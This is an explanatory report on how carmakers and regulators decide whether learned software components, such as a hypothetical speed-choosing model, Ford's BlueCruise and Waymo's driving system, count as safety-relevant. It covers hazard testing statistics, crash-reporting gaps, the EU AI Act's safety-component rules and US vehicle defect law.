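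A limit also has to be correct. The digital map in a Ford with BlueCruise could still contain a road's normal speed limit after roadworks had lowered it. Engineers have to decide what happens when the software can't determine the limit or its sources give different limits. It could use the lowest plausible limit, but then the car might slow down abruptly in fast traffic. It could also hand control of the speed back to the driver, who might not be paying attention.

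Finally, a limit helps only while it is on. BlueCruise works even if the driver has switched off emergency braking, so engineers could not count on that braking always being available. Likewise, if drivers could disable a speed limit or set it to allow 20 mph over the posted speed, the manufacturer would have to assess the speed chooser with the loosest setting a driver could select.

If a learned model reads the road signs, the manufacturer's safety case also depends on a second learned component. This is still progress, because testers can check the model's reading against the number on the sign, whereas a driver's preferred speed may itself be wrong. But the sign reader is now safety-relevant, and its worst error is reading a temporary limit of 50 as 80.

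## What can be said about failures that nobody has listed?

Engineers' list of the speed chooser's failures will be incomplete whatever method they use. They can estimate how often unlisted failures occur by testing the car and monitoring it after sale. But these estimates hold only for conditions like those already observed, and they don't show how much harm the next failure will do.

### Known and unknown situations

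ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, gives carmakers a procedure for finding hazardous behaviour in a car that has no fault. Engineers look for triggering conditions, which are features of a driving situation that set off such behaviour. Low sun shining into a camera can be one, and so can a driver's foreseeable misuse of the system. Roadworks are one triggering condition for the speed chooser.

The standard divides driving situations into four areas, shown here with examples for the speed chooser:

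| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car holds a sensible speed on an open motorway | The car speeds through roadworks, and engineers have found this out |
| Unknown | The car copes well with a type of junction that nobody has tested | The car speeds up near a certain kind of road sign, and nobody has noticed |

Engineers can work on known hazardous situations one at a time, changing the design or restricting when the function can run, then testing again until the remaining risk is acceptable. They search for unknown hazardous situations by driving long distances on varied roads, running simulations with randomly chosen conditions, and studying reports from cars in use. They can then work on each situation they find in the same way. They aim to make the set of unknown hazardous situations acceptably small, because nobody can show that it is empty.

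Nobody can measure that area directly either, so the manufacturer decides what rate of hazardous behaviour it would accept, then works out how much driving without such behaviour would support a claim that the car meets that rate.

Simulation makes it practical to try millions of combinations of conditions, but a simulator contains only what its programmers thought to include. It is therefore better at finding new combinations of familiar conditions than at finding unfamiliar conditions. The National Academies also warn that a model trained in simulation may do worse on real data.

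A car could in principle detect that a situation is new and slow down, but the National Academies explain that such detection is never perfect, because a trained model learns to represent only the aspects of an image that it needed for its training task. If a new object differs from familiar ones in some other respect, the model may treat it as familiar. The speed chooser is even less able to detect new situations. It receives only the car's position and the speeds drivers have chosen before, so it cannot tell whether there are workers on the road.

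### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in cars. Its main addition is detailed guidance on data. Developers specify what a dataset must contain, analyse how gaps or wrong labels could lead to dangerous outputs, and check the finished dataset against the specification. They also prepare an assurance argument, which links each safety claim to evidence, and plan how to monitor the AI after release and approve changes to it.

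This could help with the speed chooser. An engineer who had to write down which speeds the training data should contain near workers would have a good chance of noticing that drivers' actual speeds were unsuitable. But the document applies to AI in safety-related systems, so nobody has to write that specification if the manufacturer has already classified the speed chooser as a comfort feature.

A PAS, or publicly available specification, is an interim document. Under ISO's rules it can last three years and be extended once, by up to three more, before ISO must convert it into another kind of document or withdraw it. ISO therefore has to decide by about the end of 2027 whether to extend, convert or withdraw this edition.

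### Two estimates

The simplest estimate uses tests in which nothing went wrong. If the chance of a harmful event in each trial is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n trials with no harmful event, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n. The figure of 300 drivers for testing controllability in a HARA comes from the same calculation.

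Suppose cars with the speed chooser pass through roadworks 3,000 times during testing and nobody is hurt. The rate of injury could still be as high as one in 1,000. If 100,000 customers drive through roadworks once a week, that rate would mean 100 injuries a week.

Counting injuries is also a slow way to find a hazard. Suppose the speed chooser goes dangerously fast on every pass, and one pass in 10,000 hits a worker. The chance of completing all 3,000 test passes without hitting anyone is about 74%, so the test would probably look reassuring. A tester who compared each chosen speed with a safe speed would find the problem on the first pass.

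The other estimate, called the Good–Turing estimate, uses a log of past faults. Suppose a manufacturer has logged 10,000 faults and sorted them into kinds, and 12 kinds appear exactly once. The estimated probability that the next fault is of a new kind is then about 12/10,000, or 0.12%.

A log of 10,000 faults might contain 12 that are the only ones of their kind. Somebody who had seen the other 9,999 faults would find any one of those 12 new, but would recognize the kind of any other fault. The next fault should therefore be of a new kind with a probability of about 12 in 10,000.

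If the cars log 10,000 faults a month, engineers should expect about 12 faults next month of kinds they haven't seen. This estimate can help them decide whether to keep looking. If 1,200 kinds had appeared only once, about one fault in eight would be of a new kind, and the team would find it hard to argue that it understood its product.

### How the estimates mislead

Both calculations depend on future driving resembling past driving. If all 3,000 test passes took place on dry summer days, they provide little evidence about performance at roadworks on a wet December night. The National Academies call roads and hospitals "open worlds", where a system will encounter new objects or new diseases even when people use it only as its designers intended.

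The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 passes took place at only 30 sites, and a site's layout determines whether the speed chooser goes wrong. Engineers have then tested only 30 independent cases, and up to about 10% of sites could be dangerous.

Retraining creates a new model, so strictly speaking the count of trouble-free trials goes back to zero. Engineers can recover some of the evidence by running recorded journeys through the new model, but this won't show how drivers react to its choices. The National Academies say that systems in open worlds must adapt continually as they meet new things, but every adaptation weakens the evidence from earlier testing.

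Another weakness of the Good–Turing estimate is that it depends on how engineers sort the faults. An engineer who files every excessive speed under one heading might find no kinds that appear only once, making the estimate zero, while a colleague who files the same faults by road, weather and time of day might find hundreds. The estimate also excludes anything that is never logged. The speed chooser's behaviour in roadworks might never be logged, because the computer reports no error and many drivers would have chosen the same speed.

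Neither estimate shows how severe an unseen failure would be. The 12 new faults next month might all be flickering displays, or one might kill somebody.

### How far testing can go

Engineers knew the limits of testing well before learned components were common. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software whose failure could kill people, such as flight controls. The target for such software can be one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need three billion hours of operation without a failure to show that the software meets this target. Ten thousand machines running continuously would take about 34 years to accumulate those hours.

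Some manufacturers hoped to avoid an impractical amount of testing by having separate teams write several versions of a program, assuming that the versions would rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli replied that confirming this assumption at such low failure rates would take the same amount of testing, and that experiments with multiple versions gave reason to doubt it. The same doubt applies to a second learned component added as a backup, because two speed choosers trained on the same drivers would both speed through roadworks.

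In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that if a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. They concluded that other evidence, such as good engineering practice or the record of similar products, helps, but not nearly enough for the most demanding targets.

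Testing works better for modest claims. About 300,000 hours of driving without a dangerous failure would support a rate below one in 100,000 per hour, the least demanding level for a safety function under IEC 61508. A thousand cars driven for an hour a day would reach that total in ten months. But if they spent 1% of that time in roadworks, the 3,000 hours there would support only a rate below one in 1,000 per hour. A manufacturer could honestly report the lower rate even if dangerous failures were 100 times more frequent in roadworks.

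### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 metropolitan areas, has far more evidence from real roads than most developers of learned components. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that another tried the next day to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides in every market.

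Waymo's overall record is very good. Waymo says that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). An IIHS study found that over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*).

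Waymo and California can both be right, because the record is an average over all driving and entering a closed lane is a rare event. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, so they would not appear in its crash figures. Most of the record may also come from different conditions, because Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025. The average also combines very different results from different cities. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

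A record of 270 million miles is barely enough to judge the death rate. Even if nobody had died during those miles, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the average for all US driving. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constantly changing software makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from its record.

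In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes 13 events involving a problem it already knew about. In six events in Phoenix in April, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. In seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, they drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes the May events to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Five of the Phoenix events also happened on a single day. Treating the 13 events as independent would therefore misrepresent how the risk is distributed, because most days had no incidents and bad days had several.

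Waymo updated its software in June to recognise construction zones better and to slow down when the car might be in one. It began returning to freeways on 25 June. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The resulting recall covered 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo still had no permanent remedy at the end of November.

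Whether a situation counts as known therefore depends on how specifically engineers describe it. "Freeway construction zone" was a known hazard by May, but that phrase covers thousands of arrangements of cones, signs and traffic, and the June update evidently didn't handle all of them. If a team moves a whole category to "known and not hazardous" after fixing the examples it has seen, the category may still contain unknown hazards.

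Waymo has also kept finding new kinds of problem. Besides the two recalls over closed freeway lanes, it recalled cars for moving off while a school bus was still stopped (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), and for slowing but not stopping at flooded lanes on faster roads (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The second November recall, described in Sinkewicz's *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (2026), concerned people directing traffic by hand. These five recalls cover four kinds of problem, three of which appear only once, so the Good–Turing estimate gives a 60% chance that the next recall will be for something new. Five recalls are far too few for a precise figure, but they give little reason to think the list is nearly complete.

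### Crashes the manufacturer does not hear about

Waymo owns its cars and monitors them closely, but a carmaker that sells its cars may not find out that one has crashed. Ford learned of the fatal BlueCruise crash in San Antonio nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum. It learned of the one in Philadelphia after about a month, when investigators asked about it.

Both cars could send data to Ford by radio (telematics). But the NTSB found that Ford's system did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as whether the airbags had deployed. Ford had not designed it to detect the crashes that federal rules require carmakers to report. In Philadelphia the car called the emergency services through the driver's phone, but the crash data it sent to Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was on. Neither the police nor the NTSB could have determined whether it was on without Ford's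 help.

NHTSA requires carmakers to report certain crashes if partial automation was on in the 30 seconds before the crash, including crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital or deploy an airbag. A carmaker can report only the crashes it knows about. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while nine other carmakers reported fewer than 10 each. Of Tesla's reports, 83% came from telematics, compared with at most two of the 35 that Ford had filed.

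The NTSB considers the gap in reported crashes between Tesla and other carmakers too large to be explained by differences in how their systems perform, and concludes that the database probably doesn't show the full extent of crashes with the automation on. Tesla's cars may still crash more often with it on, or their owners may use it more. More than half of new cars from the other major carmakers can steer and control their speed together, so a handful of reports from one of them is weak evidence that its system is safe. That company may look safer because it collects less data.

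In letters sent in April, the NTSB (2026) recommended that NHTSA require new cars with partial automation to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes, and to record whether the automation was available and engaged and what alerts the driver received.

Even with these changes, this reporting rule would not cover the speed chooser's crashes, because the speed chooser leaves the steering to the driver and so isn't partial automation.

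The manufacturer's classification can make the gap worse. A manufacturer that decides the speed chooser is not safety-relevant has little reason to record what the component did before a crash, and will then have no data that could show the decision was wrong. It could avoid this with little effort by recording whether each learned component was on and what it last sent to the rest of the car, which for the speed chooser is one number and a time.

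### When to reopen the decision

A decision that a component is not safety-relevant should name the events that would make engineers look at it again:

| Event | Example for the speed chooser | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | The cruise control now accelerates harder towards the chosen speed | Whether the same output has become more dangerous |
| Retraining | The model learns from another year of journeys | Any conclusion that relied on tests or failure rates |
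| New users or places | The car goes on sale in a country that marks roadworks differently | Assumptions about drivers and roads |
| Newly connected function | Automatic steering starts using the chosen speed to plan bends | Everything that now depends on the output |
| Near miss | An owner reports braking hard to avoid a worker | Whether the analysis included this hazard |

Waymo's school bus recall shows why an update to one part can mean reconsidering whether another is safety-relevant. Waymo's cars had long had a feature, seemingly a simple courtesy, that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It caused no known problem with stopped school buses until a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while the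 bus's lights were still flashing. An engineer who reviewed only the prediction software might have seen an improvement. No collisions resulted, but Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations.

Near misses are the most useful of these events because they give a warning before anyone is hurt. One is enough to reopen the decision if the original analysis missed the hazard. If engineers had already considered the hazard and judged it rare, they should compare the number of reports with the number they expected. Someone with authority over the classification also has to read the reports, or staff may dismiss them as a nuisance, as happened with GM's stalls and the sticking gauge at Buncefield.

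A manufacturer that updates its cars every few weeks may be unable to repeat every hazard analysis each time. Tesla, for example, issued six updates to Smart Summon during one investigation. If engineers have written down why they left a component off the list, they can reopen that decision without starting again, usually by checking for a few minutes whether the reason still holds.

How much work is needed after a component is retrained depends on why the manufacturer left it off the list of safety-relevant components. If none of its possible outputs could hurt anyone, as with a component that sets the colour of a parked car's cabin lights, engineers need to check only whether it can now affect anything else. If the manufacturer left it off because it performed well in tests, each retraining removes part of that justification, and the manufacturer must either test it again or find a better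 reason.

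## How does the law draw the line?

In the EU, manufacturers have to decide before they sell a product whether an AI system in it is a "safety component". US vehicle law has no such category. Regulators there usually wait until a defect appears and then ask whether it poses an unreasonable risk to safety, whatever the manufacturer calls the feature.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its strictest product requirements on "high-risk" systems. An AI system built into a regulated product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment, a check that normally involves an outside body.

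### Convenience features under the AI Act

The European Union's current definition of a safety component comes from the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force in July 2026. Under Article 3(14), a safety component is one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property. A component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. A component therefore qualifies if it meets either the purpose test or the consequence test.

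The new Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems that serve solely non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b), also new, reverses that exclusion for any system whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety.

A manufacturer that calls a feature a convenience addresses only one of the two tests. Ford's description of BlueCruise as a convenience would help show that it has no safety function, but BlueCruise could still be a safety component because its failure could kill somebody.

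The old definition already covered components whose failure endangers people. Legislators explain in the regulation's preamble that manufacturers could not tell from the old wording which systems qualified, and that too many systems might be classified as high-risk. The new paragraphs exclude convenience features, which makes a harmless feature easier to dismiss, but they keep the consequence test for anything that could hurt people.

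Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) may weaken the test for property. Article 3(14) covers danger to property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. Suppose a learned feature on a motorboat runs the bilge pump less often to save the battery. If it runs the pump too little while the boat is moored and empty, the boat could sink without hurting anyone. The feature meets the definition in Article 3(14), but the manufacturer could argue that Article 6(1a) excludes it and Article 6(1b) doesn't reverse the exclusion. A regulator could reply that a feature able to sink a boat does not serve solely "non-safety related aspects". The preamble supports the regulator, because legislators wrote there that the definition should include systems that could harm property.

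### The Commission's examples

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission, the EU's executive, would apply the definition. The Commission published them on 19 May, about ten weeks before the amendment took effect, so they quote the old definition. They are still useful because their explanation of "safety function" is almost identical to the wording that legislators later added.

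The European Commission's guidelines were originally due by 2 February 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission’s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The Commission's page on the guidelines offers only the draft, and no final version appears to exist yet. The Commission has said it will adopt one by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. Even the final version will not be binding. As Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* points out, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national authorities will probably follow the Commission.

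None of these five examples from the draft has safety as its purpose:

| AI system | Purpose | What a failure could do | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion optimiser in a gas boiler | Save fuel | Carbon monoxide, explosion or fire | Yes, if the design allows this |
| Heating scheduler that learns a household's habits | Save energy | Discomfort or higher bills | No |
| Control of lift doors | Run the lift efficiently | Injure a passenger | Yes |
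| Lane assistance in a car | Improve the driver's experience | Steer the car into a collision | Yes |
| Targeting system for a crop sprayer | Use fewer chemicals | Spray people nearby | Yes |

The boiler example shows that a manufacturer can change the classification by changing the design. If conventional hardware reliably shuts off the gas before a bad mixture becomes dangerous, an optimiser mistake may only waste fuel. This reasoning is close to the worst-output test. The draft also tells manufacturers to consider how much influence the AI system has over the product's hazards.

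The Commission describes endangerment as an increase in hazard, which includes preventing a protective response. Nest's wave-to-silence feature could prevent such a response, so it would meet the consequence test.

The heating scheduler is less convincing as an example of a harmless system. If it learns to turn off the heating when it detects no movement, a frail person who sits still for most of the day could become dangerously cold in winter. The Commission acknowledges in a footnote that a thermostat may qualify, depending on its design and the foreseeable conditions of use, especially around children and vulnerable people. A manufacturer that copied the example without reading the footnote could stop tracing the effects too early, as GM's engineers did with stalls.

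### What the classification triggers

A high-risk label brings requirements for risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. These could help with a component like the speed chooser, because its developers would have to examine whether drivers' past speeds were suitable training data.

But for a safety component to be high-risk, the product must also require a third-party assessment. Whether it does depends on the law for the whole product, not on the AI system. Under the EU's rules for radio equipment, for example, manufacturers can generally assess a product's safety themselves. New Article 6(1c) adds that an outside assessment doesn't count if the product needs it only for risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. A smart thermostat could therefore be a safety component because its failure could harm a frail person,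 yet not be high-risk.

Some product laws let manufacturers skip the outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards, which are European technical standards for showing compliance. Under its draft guidelines, the Commission would still treat the AI system as high-risk in these cases. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that this reading covers more systems than businesses may have assumed. Borak's *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (2026) reports that business groups also object that the draft could classify too many systems as high-risk.

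The Commission's reading is sensible, because otherwise a manufacturer could avoid the AI requirements by choosing a different procedure, without making the product any safer.

Even with the label, manufacturers can still assess a product themselves under the amended Article 43 instead of hiring an outside assessor, if its product law allows this and they apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. That option is mostly theoretical for now, because the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, by October 2026 (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), as updated that month).

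Legislators cited the missing standards when they postponed the high-risk rules. The rules will now apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, and to a separate list of sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, from 2 December 2027.

Systems already on sale by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. New units of the same type and model are exempt too, so a manufacturer that starts selling a boiler optimiser in July 2028 could keep selling it for years. The regulation does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant change. Retraining creates a new model, but a manufacturer could argue that the design is the same because only the model's learned values have changed. If regulators accepted this argument, the exemption could cover components that behave very differently from the ones originally on sale.

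Of the Commission's five examples, the high-risk requirements would apply directly only to the boiler optimiser and the lift doors. Vehicles are in a separate part of the Act, Section B of Annex I, so only a few of its articles apply to them. Those articles cover the classification rule, real-world testing and amendments to other laws. EU legislators expect vehicle rules to include corresponding AI requirements "in due course".

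Calling lane assistance or the speed chooser a safety component therefore has little immediate effect on a carmaker. Even if the speed chooser is a high-risk AI system, its manufacturer will have to follow the existing approval rules for cars and whatever AI requirements the EU writes into vehicle law.

### Machinery and systems that keep learning

Until July 2026, machinery was in the same part of the AI Act as boilers and lifts, but the amendment moved it to Section B. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230. These requirements must give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028.

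European trade unions object to this change. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker, so the emergency brake does not engage. The driver stops the forklift just in time, but has no record showing whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that machinery has lost clear AI requirements and that workers may get weaker ones in their place.

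The immediate loss is smaller than this suggests, because the high-risk rules for other products don't apply until August 2028. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will get its requirements at the same time. But nobody knows yet what those requirements will contain, and if they are late or weak, machinery will be regulated less strictly than other products. Ståhl and Romani are right that standards cannot fill the gap alone, since a standard explains how to meet a legal requirement and can't create one.

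They also worry that legislators could narrow the definition of a safety component until it no longer covers AI-supported braking. The present wording is unlikely to exclude emergency braking, which easily passes the purpose test because it exists to prevent harm. A feature that chooses the forklift's speed to save time is more likely to be overlooked.

The Machinery Regulation has a special category for some learned systems. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, quotes it as covering machinery with embedded systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". Similar wording covers safety components sold separately. An outside body must assess these products, but when the system is embedded in a machine, the body assesses only that system.

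According to IBF Solutions, industry representatives consider the phrase unclear. On a narrow reading, "self-evolving" means that a system keeps learning after sale, which would exclude a model that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes. A wider reading would include any safety function whose behaviour comes from training. The narrow reading is closer to the wording, but a frozen model can also contain behaviour that nobody has noticed, so the wider reading addresses the danger better.

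On either reading, the category depends on the purpose test. Suppose the machine with the rotating blade has two learned systems. One stops the blade when it detects a hand, and the other sets the blade's speed. The hand detector ensures a safety function, so it could belong in the special category. The speed-setting system does not ensure a safety function, so it falls outside the category no matter how dangerous an excessive speed would be.

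The speed-setting system would still be a safety component under the AI Act because its failure could injure the operator. But unless the machine needs a third-party assessment for some other reason, the system would not be high-risk, and the new AI requirements would not cover it. The manufacturer would still have to assess the whole machine's risks, which might expose the problem. Machinery law therefore has the least specific requirements for the kind of learned component that manufacturers are most likely to misclassify.

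### Failures that nobody foresaw

The Commission interprets "failure or malfunctioning" broadly in its draft. The term covers complete loss of function, wrong outputs (such as failing to detect a person), late responses, and drift (a change in performance over time). A failure may also come from outside the product, for instance when the system receives data in an unforeseen format.

However, the Commission adds that the likelihood of failure must be more than "a theoretical possibility". A manufacturer could use this to dismiss any failure that nobody has observed. That would undermine the rule for learned components, whose most dangerous failures may be the ones nobody has seen.

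The law is better read as requiring evidence of the link between a wrong output and an injury in the actual product. Every learned component produces some wrong outputs, so the possibility of one is never merely theoretical. Engineers can often trace the link to injury without knowing why the model would go wrong, as when the speed chooser picks an excessive speed. The Commission supports this reading when it says that the failure must endanger people or property "in the product context", but it could easily make the point explicit in the final version.

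The word "would" in Article 6(1b) is another difficulty. The Commission's draft uses "could endanger" and "would endanger" interchangeably, but the new paragraph uses only "would". The speed chooser's manufacturer might argue that an excessive speed would not endanger anyone because the driver would brake. Grades under ISO 26262 depend on the same assumption, but the Act gives no percentages for testing it.

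The rule is hardest to apply when a system does harm without malfunctioning. Here is how it might apply to different kinds of harm involving the speed chooser:

| How the harm arises | Does the rule cover it? |
|---|---|
| The model chooses a speed far above anything the driver has ever chosen in such conditions | Yes, as a wrong output |
| The model's choices get worse as roads and traffic change | Yes, as drift |
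| The model correctly copies drivers who speed through roadworks | Unclear |
| The model chooses sensible speeds for months, and the driver stops watching for roadworks | Probably not |

The third case depends on what counts as a "failure", a word the Act does not define. The speed chooser has worked if it is judged by how well it matches the driver's habits, but it has failed if "failure" also includes not doing what safety requires.

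The Commission's crop sprayer example supports the wider meaning. The danger there is that the system does not adequately account for people nearby. A sprayer that nobody designed to detect people could endanger them without malfunctioning. The Commission apparently counts such a gap in the design as a failure, but it never says so directly, and a court might disagree.

This uncertainty probably affects few components, because one dangerous malfunction is enough to make a component a safety component. The speed chooser could output a wrong speed for many ordinary reasons and kill somebody, so it qualifies even if no engineer has thought of the roadworks problem. The uncertainty matters only for a component that is harmless when it malfunctions but can cause harm when it works.

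Once a system is subject to the high-risk requirements, Article 9 of the Act requires its manufacturer to look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks when people use the system as intended, and for risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer must also consider what it learns from monitoring the product after sale. This analysis covers more than malfunctions, so it is broader than the test for entering the high-risk category.

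### Who has to show that a feature is dangerous?

The manufacturer classifies its own AI system before selling it. The Commission notes that manufacturers have a lot of control over the purpose test, because they state a system's purpose in its instructions, technical documents and advertising. They have less control over the consequence test, which depends on how the system behaves and what it can affect.

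The Commission names the system's architecture and its "failure modes and effects" as key evidence for the consequence test. For a learned component, the architecture is the stronger evidence, because a failure modes and effects analysis lists only the failures that engineers thought of.

If a manufacturer decides that a system on the Act's list of sensitive uses isn't high-risk, it must document its reasons. The Act has no equivalent duty for a manufacturer that decides a feature in a product isn't a safety component. Product laws generally require a risk assessment of the whole product, so some written analysis should exist, but it may not explain that decision. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, advises companies to keep a written record of their reasons if their classification contradicts the Commission's guidelines.

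An authority that disagrees would have to explain how the feature could endanger people, which may be difficult without the manufacturer's data. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring manufacturers to give a short written reason for every AI feature they leave out. A single sentence would be enough for a music recommender in a toy.

### US vehicle law

US federal standards cover particular parts of a car, such as brakes and airbags. Carmakers certify that their cars meet these standards and don't need government approval before selling a car. A feature with no specific standard, such as the speed chooser, comes under the general law on defects.

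Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, a carmaker that learns of a safety-related defect must notify NHTSA and the cars' owners and provide a remedy. NHTSA can order a recall if the carmaker refuses. The defect may be in a car's performance, construction, components or materials. It is safety-related if it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident, regardless of the feature's purpose or name.

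The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, developed the test in several cases called *United States v. General Motors*. In 1975 it considered pickup truck wheels that sometimes broke after owners overloaded the trucks with heavy campers. The court held that a part can be defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation, and that failures caused by foreseeable owner abuse count. The government did not have to identify the engineering cause.

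This helps with learned components because a pattern of dangerous behaviour could be enough, without NHTSA having to work out what a model had learned.

Two decisions in 1977 concerned how much danger is unreasonable. One involved a steering part in Cadillacs that could break and leave the driver unable to steer. GM argued that it usually broke during slow manoeuvres such as parking, but the court still found the risk unreasonable. The other involved carburettors that could leak fuel and cause engine fires. The court held that a defect is safety-related if it can cause something as dangerous as a sudden engine fire and is certain to do so in at least some future cases. The government does not have to wait for many injuries.

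The same reasoning can apply to a stall in traffic. This supports the Center for Auto Safety's argument that GM should have recalled its ignition switches because of the stalls alone. Calling the stalls a matter of "customer convenience" gave GM no legal protection.

Under US law, a car can have a defect even if it works as designed. In its 2016 guidance on automated vehicle technology, NHTSA warned that a design may pose an unreasonable risk if it fails to guard against foreseeable distraction or mistakes by drivers. Fiat Chrysler's gear lever had no broken part, and the defect NHTSA alleges in BlueCruise doesn't depend on a malfunction either. A speed chooser that copied drivers perfectly and took cars through roadworks too fast could therefore have a defect under US law, while its status under the EU's wording would be debatable.

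But if a carmaker refuses a recall and the dispute goes to court, the government has to prove its case. In 1988, in another *United States v. General Motors*, the same appeals court upheld a ruling for GM over cars whose rear wheels allegedly locked too early during braking. The government had many complaints about skidding, but drivers of any car can skid, and it failed to prove that a defect in these cars was responsible. Complaints about the speed chooser might not be enough either, because drivers of any car can speed through roadworks. NHTSA would need to show that cars with the speed chooser behaved worse than comparable cars, or that the speeds it chose were dangerous in themselves.

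The risk must also be serious enough. NHTSA closed its Smart Summon investigation after low-speed collisions but no injuries.

The greatest weakness of the US approach is that it depends on somebody noticing the problem. The crash-reporting rule for partial automation would not cover the speed chooser, so NHTSA might learn of the danger only from owners' complaints. But an owner whose car entered roadworks too fast might blame the driver.
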